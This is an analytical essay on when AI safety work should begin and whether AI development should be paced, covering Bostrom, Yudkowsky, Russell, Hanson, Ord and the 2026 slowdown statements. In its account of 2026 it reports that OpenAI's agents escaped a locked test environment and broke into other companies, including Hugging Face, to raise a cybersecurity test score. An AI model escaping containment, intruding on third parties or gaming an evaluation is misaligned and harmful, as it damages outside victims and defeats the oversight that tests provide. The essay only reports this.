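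In the same paper, Bostrom proposed a general policy he called differential technological development. He doubted that people could permanently prevent a feasible and useful technology, but thought they might change the order in which technologies arrived, by holding back the dangerous ones and speeding up those that protect against them. With nanotechnology, the aim would be to have defences ready before many independent groups could make weapons. Superintelligence is an awkward case for this policy because it is both dangerous and protective.

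Bostrom returned to the question in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) and distinguished state risks from step risks. People face a state risk, such as an asteroid impact, for as long as they remain in a certain situation, so the total danger grows with time. A step risk comes from making a transition, and its size depends mainly on how well people have prepared. Superintelligence is largely a step risk. If it arrives early, it could shorten humanity's exposure to state risks, while a later arrival would allow more time to learn how to control it.

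The case for getting superintelligence first therefore needs four claims:

- People will build superintelligence sooner or later.
- Something else threatens disaster in the meantime.
- A superintelligence would remove that threat.
- Waiting would not make the superintelligence much safer.

The obvious objection to the third claim is that a superintelligence protects nobody if it can't be controlled and doesn't happen to be benevolent. It might well prevent a nanowar, but only by killing the people who would have fought it. A later superintelligence, however, might be just as uncontrollable. Whether to wait therefore depends on how much safety people would gain by waiting and how dangerous the wait would be, as it did in Yudkowsky's dispute with den Otter.

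Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, credits Binder (2021) with a model in which people should wait until the proportional improvement in safety from another year of research falls to the yearly background risk of death from other disasters. Suppose a year of research raises the probability of a safe superintelligence from 50 to 52 percent, a proportional gain of 4 percent. Waiting that year is worthwhile if the chance of some other fatal disaster during it is less than about 4 percent. In 2000 Yudkowsky thought research could not raise the probability at all, and if so, even a very small outside danger is a reason to hurry.

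The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed an "AI Nanny" to protect humanity without going straight to superintelligence. It would be more intelligent than humans, but not vastly so. It would use worldwide surveillance and a large force of robots to stop people from destroying themselves with nanotechnology or other inventions. Its designers would strongly inhibit it from changing its goals or greatly increasing its own intelligence, and it would have to hand over power within 200 years.

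A guardian with limited intelligence might be easier to control than a full superintelligence. But its designers would still have to know how to make an AI keep its goals, stay within its limits and give up power on schedule, and they would have to get this right before connecting it to the robots. Solving those problems would also solve much of what makes superintelligence dangerous.

Shulman and Armstrong considered a less deliberate version, in which a state gains a decisive advantage from early AI systems and uses them to enforce safety rules, giving everyone a chance to "go slow" afterwards. They also explained that a race makes this hard to reach, because an accident would threaten all of humanity while the winner would get most of the benefits. States that underestimate the risk are therefore more likely to lead.

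A recent parody of Yudkowsky's old argument starts with Bostrom's 2013 estimate that the future could contain 10^52 lives. A 1 in 10^40 chance of saving them is worth 10^12 lives, so at $3,000 per life donors should be willing to spend $3 quadrillion on rushing to build a Friendly AI before nanobots kill everyone. The multiplication is correct, but an enormous future makes the decision more important without showing whether to rush or delay. The same numbers would justify spending $3 quadrillion on delay if delay also had a 1 in 10^40 chance of helping.

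### The calls to slow down

By the 2020s AI itself had become the main danger in these arguments, and building it first no longer seemed an obvious defence. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, was gathering signatures for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that people could build it safely and there was strong public support for doing so. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 signatures, including those of five Nobel laureates. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI had published a book the previous month calling for a global ban on advanced AI, the computers needed for it and research into better algorithms.

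In July 2026, AI companies' own employees made a much milder request in a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. This could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results, but each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories therefore asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace. They wanted the ability to slow AI development but did not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder noted in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

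The statement followed OpenAI's disclosure a week earlier that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) recounts. The agents had broken into at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test. In a prisoner's dilemma, everyone would be better off cooperating, but each has a reason not to. Here, a company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals and gains the world little extra time.

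In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz counted 1,224 signatories and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the statement. An outside tally he quotes found 546 names from Anthropic, about 10 percent of its staff, and 350 from OpenAI, about 3 percent. The statement's careful wording allowed people to sign for very different reasons. One OpenAI employee wrote that he was not in favour of stopping, while his colleague Leo Gao described a deadly race that people had to slow down to survive.

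Soares thought the wording too soft. He compared the situation to a bridge whose engineers disagreed over whether it had a 2 percent or a 90 percent chance of collapse. He argued that the authorities would close such a bridge at once, and that nobody would begin by praising the better commutes it might bring. Mowshowitz agreed that the statement understated the danger, but he thought fewer people would have signed a stronger one.

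In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for AI progress to slow immediately, because AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors and the Hugging Face break-in had shown what a swarm of badly behaved agents might do. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the whole internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. He proposed that companies admit permanent outside evaluators, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and that governments then seek a global agreement.

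Amodei also explained that he had seen little sense in the 2023 proposals for a pause because nobody had a good answer for what to do with the time. The models of that year could barely act on their own or deceive anyone, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He now considered the available models a "gold mine" of information about how AI goes wrong. He thought that if a slowdown gained "an extra year or two" before models reached critical capabilities, researchers could use it to reduce the risk greatly.

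So his argument depends on when the pause happens, how long it lasts, and whether the world gets through the extra time safely. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he insisted that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and he supported restrictions on selling China advanced chips. The competitor he worried about was another government, whereas in Yudkowsky's plan it was another technology.

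Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that the industry needed to control the pace of frontier AI development. In a letter on the New York State Assembly (2026) website, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the companies to work together because they thought coordination was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. The US and Chinese governments, which mattered most, were less receptive. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

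Two months later, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined possible legislation, including risk assessments, audits and speed limits on AI systems that improve AI. He denied that his company's strategy meant "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI", which fairly describes what the Singularity Institute set out to do. He also rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster, which is close to what Yudkowsky believed in 2000.

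Amodei's position still contains part of the older argument. He opposed a stop or a pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He also admitted that staying ahead gives a company more influence over its competitors' safety practices but accelerates the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence to set a good example, and that its racing encourages others to race. The good example has to outweigh the time lost to faster development, and Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's standards are too low for that.

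The essay also gave a first figure for the slowdown. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it in research to make later models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considered this extremely inadequate. He supposed that fully self-improving AI might need six more generations to reach a critical level. Six 14-day waits total 84 days, far less than a year or two. Amodei had called the measure an experiment and a small first step. The waits would also be a larger share of the total time if each generation took only a few weeks.

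Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, had earlier compared the industry to a car driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He wrote that Amodei had seemed to be offering to slow to 50, but that it now looked more like 85, when the driver ought to stop. The comparison leaves out competitors, who are Amodei's main reason for not stopping. But it correctly suggests that slowing down is of limited use unless developers also find out where the danger lies.

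### The case against delay

In his 2026 paper, Bostrom argues against long delays without relying on nanotechnology or a hostile government. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligence could develop cures for disease and ageing. He therefore compares building one to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, rather than to Russian roulette, because a person who declines to play Russian roulette is safe.

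In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live without superintelligence. If a superintelligence turns out well, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, and they can expect about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately kills everyone with probability x. The launch increases life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that x must be below about 97 percent. That startling figure depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to the original 40, the highest acceptable risk is one in three.

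The comparison is also between launching immediately and never launching, and hardly anyone has to choose between those two. Bostrom goes on to ask how long people should wait if research gradually lowers the risk. Each year of waiting costs the average person about a 2.5 percent chance of dying before the launch. Applying his two life expectancies to a steady fall in risk gives these waits, if people value every year of life equally:

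| Fall in risk per year | Wait if the risk is now 20% | Wait if it is now 50% | Wait if it is now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | 14 years |
| 5% | none | 9 years | 18 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

(A fall of 10 percent means, for example, from 50 percent to 45 percent.) The longest waits come when research moves at an intermediate speed, because very slow research makes waiting pointless unless the risk is extremely high, and very fast research soon makes further waiting unnecessary. Bostrom's results follow the same pattern, and he finds that the best delay is usually a single-digit number of years.

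He also thinks the timing of a delay matters. Before anyone has a system capable of becoming a superintelligence, researchers can only study its predecessors. Once they have one, they can test it directly and use it to help with the research, so he expects a burst of safety progress in the first weeks or months. He therefore thinks people should move quickly until they have such a system and then pause briefly before using it widely, a policy he summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In some versions of the model, they should even speed up the early stage.

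Bostrom and Amodei disagree less than their titles suggest, since both would use a fairly short delay to study real systems. Amodei thinks researchers can already learn enough from today's models to justify slowing down, whereas Bostrom expects the best opportunity to come later. Bostrom's plan is riskier in one respect, because it relies on competing companies to stop when they have the most to gain from continuing. He warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

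He doesn't recommend fixing the length of the pause in advance either. If tests can reveal something about how dangerous a system is, people should launch it sooner if it keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. This is better than a fixed pause only if the people in charge are willing to act on a bad result.

The model counts only people who are already alive. Among them, the old and the seriously ill have more reason to want an early launch than the young and healthy. If people who don't yet exist count too, deaths from ageing are a weaker reason to hurry, because humanity can survive them. The background danger is then the chance of extinction from other causes. If that chance is 0.1 percent a year, and the risk from superintelligence starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the rule Bostrom credits to Binder gives a wait of about 38 years, compared with about 9 in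 the table.

Bostrom had shown in 2003 that a very long delay could be worthwhile from this wider point of view if it made extinction less likely. *Superintelligence* ends by calling the reduction of existential risk humanity's main moral priority, at least from an impersonal and secular perspective. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* accelerationist and finds that position abhorrent in the present circumstances. But Bostrom had limited his conclusion at the start of the paper's forum version, where he writes that other important factors would affect the best timing all things considered, and that he had left the existential-risk analysis for future work "which might never get done".

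## Whether urgency depends on an early date

Many of the people who wanted safety research to start at once did not expect superintelligence soon, so an early date can't be the whole reason for their urgency. Bostrom gave superintelligence less than a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2033. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a well-known AI textbook, suggested a timeline of about eighty years in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He still insisted that researchers start changing how they build AI now, which Hanson complained about in a 2020 review, *Russell's Human Compatible*.

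### Lead time

Russell (2019), in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, argues that the right time to start worrying about a problem depends both on when it will occur and on how long people need to solve it. If safety work needs a lead time of L years to be useful and starts s years from now, it will be too late if the technology arrives in less than s + L years.

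Suppose the work needs 15 years and everyone knows that the technology will arrive in exactly 50. People who start in ten years will finish in year 25, so the delay does no harm. They could safely wait for 35 years.

Now suppose that nobody knows the date, and that the technology has the same chance of arriving every year until it does. If the median arrival is M years away, the probability that it arrives within t years is

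1 − 2^(−t/M).

For work that needs 15 years, this gives:

| Median arrival | Chance of arrival each year | Chance of being too late, starting now | Chance of being too late, starting in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 years away | 2.7% | 34% | 50% |
| 50 years away | 1.4% | 19% | 29% |
| 100 years away | 0.7% | 10% | 16% |

If the median is 50 years away, the delay that used to be harmless now adds about ten percentage points to the chance of being too late. The median hasn't changed, so the added risk comes from the uncertainty. An earlier median also increases the risk. The same delay adds 16 points if the median is 25 years away, but only 6 if it is 100 years away.

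A constant yearly chance is a rather extreme assumption, because it puts a lot of probability on very early arrivals. A bell curve centred on year 50, with a standard deviation of 20 years, puts the chance of being too late at 4 percent for people who start now and 11 percent for those who wait ten years. With a standard deviation of 10 years, the chance is only 0.6 percent even for those who wait. So people have a good reason to wait if they are very sure that the technology is distant, but a much weaker one if they think it is only probably distant.

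The time needed to prepare can also be uncertain. Russell imagines that astronomers detect a large asteroid that will hit the Earth in 2069. He argues that nobody would wait until 2068 to start on a solution, because nobody can say in advance how long it will take. A project to deflect an asteroid might be equally likely to need 15 years or 45. People who know the impact date 50 years ahead will succeed in either case if they start immediately, but they will have only a 50 percent chance if they wait ten years.

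### The message from space

Russell's best-known illustration is a message from aliens. He used it in a 2014 newspaper article written with Hawking and two other physicists, *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*. They wrote that if a superior civilisation told us it would arrive in a few decades, we would hardly reply, "OK, call us when you get here – we'll leave the lights on". In the *Human Compatible* version, recounted in TIME's *Stuart Russell*, the aliens expect to arrive in 30 to 50 years and receive an automatic reply that humanity is out of the office.

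This is a good answer to people who accept that superintelligence may come in a few decades but think they can ignore it because that is so far off. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni seemed to hold this view when he described anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon". MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* replied by asking whether people should ignore a catastrophic risk just because most experts think it is more than 25 years away. In the table above, even with a median of 50 years, there is a 19 percent chance that people who start today will be too late.

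Andrew Ng, another AI researcher, had compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell answered that nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, whereas companies and governments are already spending huge sums on making AI more capable. He thought a better comparison was a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

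In the alien analogy, the aliens have told us that they are coming and roughly when, but neither is certain with superintelligence. Hanson wrote in his review that the actual warning was much vaguer, more like being told that some sort of "thing" will "interact" with us at some future time. He compared it to a warning about nuclear weapons in 1500, when nobody could have done much about them.

Hanson assumes that AI is at a stage like that of nuclear weapons in 1500, which is the point in dispute. In 1500 nobody knew any of the relevant physics, and there was practically no chance that anyone would build a nuclear weapon within the next few decades. By 1939 physicists had discovered nuclear fission, though some of them were still confident that it would never be a useful source of energy. Russell is right if AI is at a stage more like 1939, but it is unclear how anyone would know.

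### Waiting for a clear sign

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with roughly the breadth of human ability. Some people proposed leaving safety work until there were clear signs that AGI was close. Yudkowsky (2017) argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that such signs would not come, at least not in time.

Yudkowsky began with a 1968 experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Students reported the smoke 75 percent of the time when they were alone, but only 10 percent of the time when they sat with two actors who ignored it. He thought people were afraid of looking foolish in front of others who seemed calm. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so they can all leave without embarrassment. He expected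 many warning signs about AI, but no shared signal that would let people act on them without embarrassment.

As in his reply to Aaronson, he drew his historical evidence from flight and nuclear energy. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he supervised the first one. If even the people who went on to succeed could not predict it, he argued, outsiders had no hope of doing so, because they judge how far off a technology is by what they themselves know how to do, while its arrival date depends on what the best-informed people in the world know.

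At one conference, a panel of prominent AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive achievement that they were very confident AI could not manage within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One named a robot that could put away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them. The other doubted that programs would reach 80 or 90 percent on Winograd schemas, short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. Programs were scoring 50 to 60 percent at the time, and a paper soon reported about 70 percent.

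Yudkowsky concluded that the panel was confident about the distant future without having a real model of progress. This criticism is fair, but it applies equally to anyone who is confident of an early date. He accepted this, writing that neither he nor anyone else could predict the details.

In 2017 Katja Grace and colleagues reported a survey of AI researchers. One group gave a 50 percent chance that machines would do every occupation better and more cheaply than people within 121 years. Another group, asked about every task instead, gave the same chance within 44 years. Yudkowsky took the gap as another reason for doubt, a sign that people were giving estimates they had no way to make. One reader suggested a less damning explanation, that the first group had already answered questions about several particular occupations and may have wanted to put each harder one later than the last.

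Another reader compared the situation to rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. You should expect to need 20 more rolls however many you have already made, even just before the 1 comes up. The constant yearly chance in the table works the same way, so a person who correctly puts the median 50 years away will keep putting it 50 years away until the technology arrives.

Yudkowsky chose historical cases in which the technology surprised people, which weakens his argument. Nanotechnology is the opposite kind of case, since the laboratory news that convinced him it was close turned out to mean little. That supports his claim that people can't tell which signs matter, but it also means that even many exciting results aren't enough to justify urgency.

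Yudkowsky's prediction has held up only partly. In 2017 he expected sceptics, even a year or two before AGI, to point out that AI couldn't write computer science papers or hold a sensible conversation. AI systems can now do both, and there is still no agreement on how close AGI is. In *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) mentions a recent article in *Nature* which argued that current systems already count as AGI, while the forecaster Ege Erdil put the full automation of remote work at about 2045. Yudkowsky also thought that nobody would be able to call AGI imminent without fear of looking stupid, but the public calls to slow down in 2026 suggest that much of that fear has gone.

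### How much warning a takeoff would give

People can safely wait for a sign only if the time between the sign and the danger is at least as long as the lead time. A sudden takeoff, in which AI goes from modest ability to overwhelming power very quickly, would leave almost no time between the sign and the danger.

In his 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky expected an extraordinarily fast takeoff. According to *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, he thought it at least plausible that economic output could rise by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week, once an AI had developed the necessary nanotechnology. If he was right, any safety work not finished before the takeoff would be useless.

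In *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now* (2017), Robin Hanson described a scenario in which a small team's AI becomes more powerful than the rest of the world put together within "hours to months". He thought this unlikely, but agreed that it would be a good reason to start early. Without that scenario, he saw little reason for society to do much yet. Firms and governments are already more powerful than individuals, and people mostly keep them under control through law, competition, social norms and politics. He expected the same methods to work on AI, and wanted to deal with any failures as they appeared. In *Conversation with Robin Hanson on AI risk and forecasting* (2019), he still expected to see concrete signs of trouble before it was too late.

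The computer engineer Wei Dai replied to him in *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*, arguing that even if many AIs became powerful at the same time, people might not keep their property once machines were far more capable than them. Building an AI with the right values might also cost more, so if careless developers deployed theirs first, a safer one might never catch up. A change that seemed gradual to fast-thinking machines could still be quick for people.

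Dai also thought the safest approaches might depend on hard philosophical problems that could take a century to solve. If so, it would be "pretty hopeless" to start only once there was a clear ten-year warning. This argument doesn't require a sudden takeoff. A ten-year takeoff would seem slow to Yudkowsky, but anyone who started 15 years of work when it began would not finish in time.

A fast takeoff would make late warning signs useless, but that is a reason to start safety work today only if there is a real chance of a takeoff fairly soon. If people somehow knew that no takeoff could happen for a century, they could put off 15 years of work for 85 years, however sudden the takeoff would be.

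The exchange between Dai and Hanson supports this. Dai admitted that he knew of no really good argument for AGI within the next few decades. He quoted the safety researcher Paul Christiano, who gave a 15 percent chance that human labour would be obsolete within 10 years and 35 percent within 20. Hanson called these figures "crazy extreme" and offered to bet against them, because he thought a century of steady automation implied a much later date. On Christiano's figures, a ten-year project had a 15 percent chance of being too late if it began at once and 35 percent if it began ten years later. On Hanson's view, waiting added much less risk. They had begun by disagreeing about the speed of the takeoff, but they also disagreed about its date.

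### Work on the wrong kind of system

An early start doesn't help if people prepare for something that never arrives. The Singularity Institute's programming language, Flare, is a useful test case. The foreword to its 2001 documentation, "Earth Needs Flare", promised concepts that "have never been seen before" and said that people who learned to read the language would think about programming differently, even if they never wrote a line of it.

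A new programming language, Flare, seemed urgent when the expected date was 2010. An accurate forecast would not have saved the project, because Flare was meant for programmers who would write an AI's mind by hand, and the people who trained large neural networks mostly used ordinary languages such as Python.

Flare was a tool for building AI, so it is only indirect evidence about safety research. The institute's later work on Löb's theorem is more direct evidence. It concerned systems that rewrite themselves and check the result by proof. Today's leading systems don't do this, although some future system might.

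Yudkowsky's worry in *Creating Friendly AI*, that programmers would misdescribe what they wanted, has lasted better, and Russell shares it in *Human Compatible*. He wants to replace machines that pursue a fixed objective with machines that learn what people prefer, partly by observing their behavior. So an early researcher could at least identify a question that still mattered after the technology changed, though neither man had solved it.

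Hanson doubted that even Russell's general approach would suit the AI that eventually arrived. He pointed to Drexler, who by then was writing about AI and had proposed that advanced AI might consist of many separate services, none of them acting on the whole world. Russell's expensive change to the entire field might then be unnecessary. Hanson thought engineers had almost always waited for a fairly concrete design before working out how to prevent particular failures.

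### Leaving the work to people who will know more

The further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and what would help. Ord calls this nearsightedness in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). Someone who spends a decade on AI safety may later find that they chose the wrong part of the problem, or that other researchers would have done the same work anyway. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

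That could easily outweigh the lower chance of finishing in time in the worked example. With a median of 25 years, people who start now have a 66 percent chance of finishing in time, and people who wait ten years have a 50 percent chance. Waiting is better if it makes their work more than 1.32 times as valuable. This threshold falls to 1.15 with a median of 50 years and 1.07 with a median of 100 years. If Ord's factor of ten was right, they should have waited in all three cases.

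This comparison assumes that the knowledge will arrive even if nobody starts early, and that a person can work now or later but not both. Hanson made a similar assumption about money. He argued that solving a problem depends mostly on the total resources people devote to it, so they should save and invest until they know more. Ord's figures suggest that after two or three decades in ordinary investments, their money might pay for twice as much work.

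Dai answered that the field was short of talented researchers, and that postponing one researcher's work on safety wouldn't provide two researchers later. Others in the discussion doubted that a late rush of effort would succeed. One wrote that fifty Einsteins would not have found general relativity fifty times as fast. Another guessed that a software team's output grows only with the logarithm of its size. If so, a team of 10 would have to grow to 100 to finish in half the time, and a team of 100 would have to grow to 10,000.

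The same person noticed an exception for problems that a small group could solve with a single breakthrough. Many independent groups would each have their own chance of making it, so doubling the number of groups would roughly double the rate of success. Nobody knows whether AI safety is such a problem. Ord was least certain about this part of his argument, because the business examples he knew of suggested starting only a couple of years ahead.

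Yudkowsky objected that people who say "later" often have no particular time in mind. In MIRI's early years, he noticed that people who planned to donate "next year" quite often had the same plan a year later. He wanted anyone who intended to work on AI safety later to spend a couple of hours every six months devising the best scheme they could, and to publish it even if it wasn't good enough. This would make it harder to wait out of habit, though it wouldn't show that waiting was a mistake.

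### Warnings without a date

People who give warnings have an obvious reason to leave out dates. *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?* (Dihal, 2020) recounts that someone at a World Economic Forum meeting asked Russell when superintelligence would arrive. He guessed within his children's lifetime and stressed that this was off the record. A newspaper article about it appeared less than two hours later.

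But an undated warning is hard to refute, because there is no day by which it must come true, and it is easy to make one about almost anything. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that the space industry has no fire alarm for an alien invasion either. If people already have grounds to take a danger seriously, the lack of a reliable sign is a good reason not to wait for one, but it is not itself a reason to believe the danger is serious.

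In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares call for a ban without giving a date for the disaster they warn of. The title is a conditional, and they treat the timing of superintelligence as much harder to predict than the result, so the passage of time can't refute their warning. It would be refuted if someone built a superintelligence with something like present methods and everyone survived, but people who believe the book think that test is too dangerous to try. People can still test parts of the argument beforehand, for instance by checking whether developers can reliably give AI systems the goals they intend.

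The ban doesn't need a precise date, since it only has to begin before anyone builds the machine. But a government facing several dangers needs at least rough dates to decide which to work on first. Suppose two dangers are equally deadly and each needs 15 years of preparation, but one has a median arrival time of 25 years and the other 100. Delaying work by ten years adds 16 percentage points to the chance of being too late for the nearer danger, compared with 6 for the more distant one. If the government can only start on one, it should start on the nearer one, but it can't make that choice if all it knows is that both could happen at any time.

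Giving a range of dates with probabilities solves much of this problem. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, and he thinks there is an 80 percent chance of it arriving between 3 and 100 years from now. He defines transformative AI, roughly, as AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His range is very wide, but a government can still compare it with its estimates for other dangers. He warns officials against simply picking the part of the range they like best. An early date can justify preparation even if it is unlikely, just as a 20 percent chance of a volcano erupting next year would justify preparing the town beside it.

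### Which work to do first

Ord thought in 2014 that some kinds of work lose value if people put them off, even when the danger is decades away:

- **Course setting** means working out whether a movement is heading in the right direction. The sooner people correct a mistake, the less effort they waste.
- **Self-improvement** includes education and better-run organisations. People who gain a skill early have longer to use it.
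- **Growth** includes investing money and recruiting others. Ord thought that an hour spent building a movement early on could produce a hundred hours of work later.
- **Work with many successive stages** has to start early because nobody can do the last stage first, however many people join in.

He recommended concentrating on the first three for about a decade and leaving most research on specific risks until later. He based this on a survey in which the median expert gave human-level AI a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2040. He allowed for some early research, because it could show whether a risk was credible and attract academics to the subject. He also warned that a movement that grows too fast may lose its original values or collapse.

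Ord's later examples support the case for growth. About ten years before his 2026 essay, Allan Dafoe told him he was trying to found a field called AI governance, and Ord didn't know what he meant. The field now has hundreds of practitioners. Ord had also hesitated to write *The Precipice*, his book on existential risks, because he feared that AGI might come too soon for it to matter. He has since met many people who work on those risks because they read it. Both examples are successes, and a fair test would also count the early projects that led nowhere.

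He now thinks he was too quick to rule out writing another book. A book takes about five years to have much effect, and he gives transformative AI about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within that time, so the book keeps 80 percent of the value it would have without a deadline. He adds that direct work on AI safety has an extra advantage now because fewer people are doing it than probably will be later.

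A 15-year project begun in 2026 would finish in 2041, three years after Ord's median, so on his estimate it would more likely than not be too late. To be as good a choice as a project that people could finish almost immediately, it would have to be worth more than twice as much if finished in time.

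## How the advocates revised their dates

Yudkowsky moved his date for the Singularity and later mostly stopped giving one. Bostrom widened the range that his calculation supported, then explained that his paper had claimed less than readers might think. Vinge kept his range of years but changed his list of developments that could cause the Singularity.

| Who | Original date | Later statement | Stated reason |
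|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge (1993) | Singularity between 2005 and 2030 | The same range (2010) | Hardware was on track and there were many routes |
| Yudkowsky (1996) | Singularity in 2021 | About 2008, or as late as 2020 (2001) | He thought he could build the AI himself, with much less computing power |
| Bostrom (1997) | Superhuman AI by about 2033 | Less than 50 percent likely by 2033 (2008) | He had only outlined the case for the early date |
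| Yudkowsky (2000) | Nanotechnology by about 2010 | A general disavowal of his writing from 2001 or earlier (undated) | None specific to the date |

### Moving the date

In January 2001 Jim Fehlinger, a member of the Extropians' list, remarked to Yudkowsky that Yudkowsky's date for the Singularity kept getting closer. Fehlinger remembered it as 2035, then 2025, and now 2008, before he expected to pay off his mortgage. He may have misremembered, since the 1996 calculation that AI Impacts lists gave 2021, but Yudkowsky didn't dispute the earlier dates. Yudkowsky replied that his range still went up to 2020, so Fehlinger should keep paying the mortgage, but that 2025 now seemed "ridiculously far" beyond the expected date.

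His main reason was that he no longer imagined the first superintelligence as a project for the whole human race, run on everyone's computers joined together. He now believed he had worked out how to build it himself on a Beowulf network, a cluster of ordinary computers. This also makes 2008 hard to compare with the plan's CRNS date of 2020, because the new date included the effect of his own project. Some of the twelve-year difference comes from his confidence in that project rather than from news about AI.

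He also reduced his estimate of the computing power needed for human-level intelligence by "three or four orders of magnitude". Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, so he argued that the brain needs an enormous number of them working in parallel to do what a fast chip could do one step at a time. He wrote that even a spreadsheet would need massively parallel hardware if each processor ran at 200 steps a second.

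If computing power doubles every 12 to 18 months, a thousandfold reduction in the computing power required brings the forecast date forward by 10 to 15 years, and a ten-thousandfold reduction brings it forward by 13 to 20. The larger reduction could account for the entire move from 2025 to 2008.

Yudkowsky's argument shows only that the brain may use parallel hardware to make up for slow parts. To get a factor of a thousand from this, he needed to know how much of the brain's activity a serial program could skip, which nobody knew. The neural networks that later succeeded ran on graphics processors, which researchers chose because they do many calculations at once.

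He gave faster progress in nanotechnology as another reason, along with smaller surprises in cognitive science and commercial AI. So a year after publishing the plan, he still thought nanotechnology was ahead of schedule. He didn't mention any particular result.

Sometime between July 2000 and April 2001, Yudkowsky also added a note at the top of *The Plan to Singularity* saying that much of it was obsolete, because he now thought the job would be easier than he had planned for. He wrote that the technological timeline had been "compressed into three stages of a seed AI", which a private team would design.

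He had argued in the plan that a mind was too complex for any one project with realistic funding to build. The note attributes the change to a better understanding of seed AI, described in the second version of "Coding a Transhuman AI". He kept the old plan as a fallback in case the problem proved harder than he expected.

He had therefore moved his predicted date earlier because of a design that nobody had tested. A working prototype that did more than expected would have been a good reason to do so, but a new theory is much weaker evidence because its author has not yet found its flaws.

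Bostrom based his early updates on measurable evidence. He reported in October 1998, in the first of four postscripts to his paper on superintelligence, that the US Department of Energy had ordered an $85 million computer that would perform 10^13 operations per second in 2000. The original paper had mentioned an order for a $94 million machine less than a third as fast. He judged the new one to be on or slightly ahead of the Moore's law trend.

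By August 2000 he thought hardware was advancing "somewhat faster than expected", mainly because of IBM's plans for Blue Gene. He added that software progress was harder to quantify. He proposed measuring hardware by how much computing $100 million would buy, because IBM was gaining speed by using more processors rather than much faster ones.

Blue Gene was less far ahead of schedule than Bostrom had expected. IBM was aiming for more than 10^15 operations per second by about 2005, but when Bostrom wrote again in October 2005, the fastest machine, Blue Gene/L, had reached 2.6 × 10^14, about a quarter of that. Speed had therefore doubled every 12 or 13 months since 1997, close to the faster of his two original assumptions. Hardware was on schedule, and it had seemed ahead in 2000 because the estimate counted a machine that IBM had not yet built.

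### Widening the range

In the 2005 postscript, Bostrom reported that computers had passed Moravec's estimate of the brain's power, which was the news that most favoured an early date. He added that researchers had since imitated the early stages of hearing on a computer and scaled up from that to reach the same figure, 10^14. This made Moravec's estimate more credible because it no longer depended on the retina alone.

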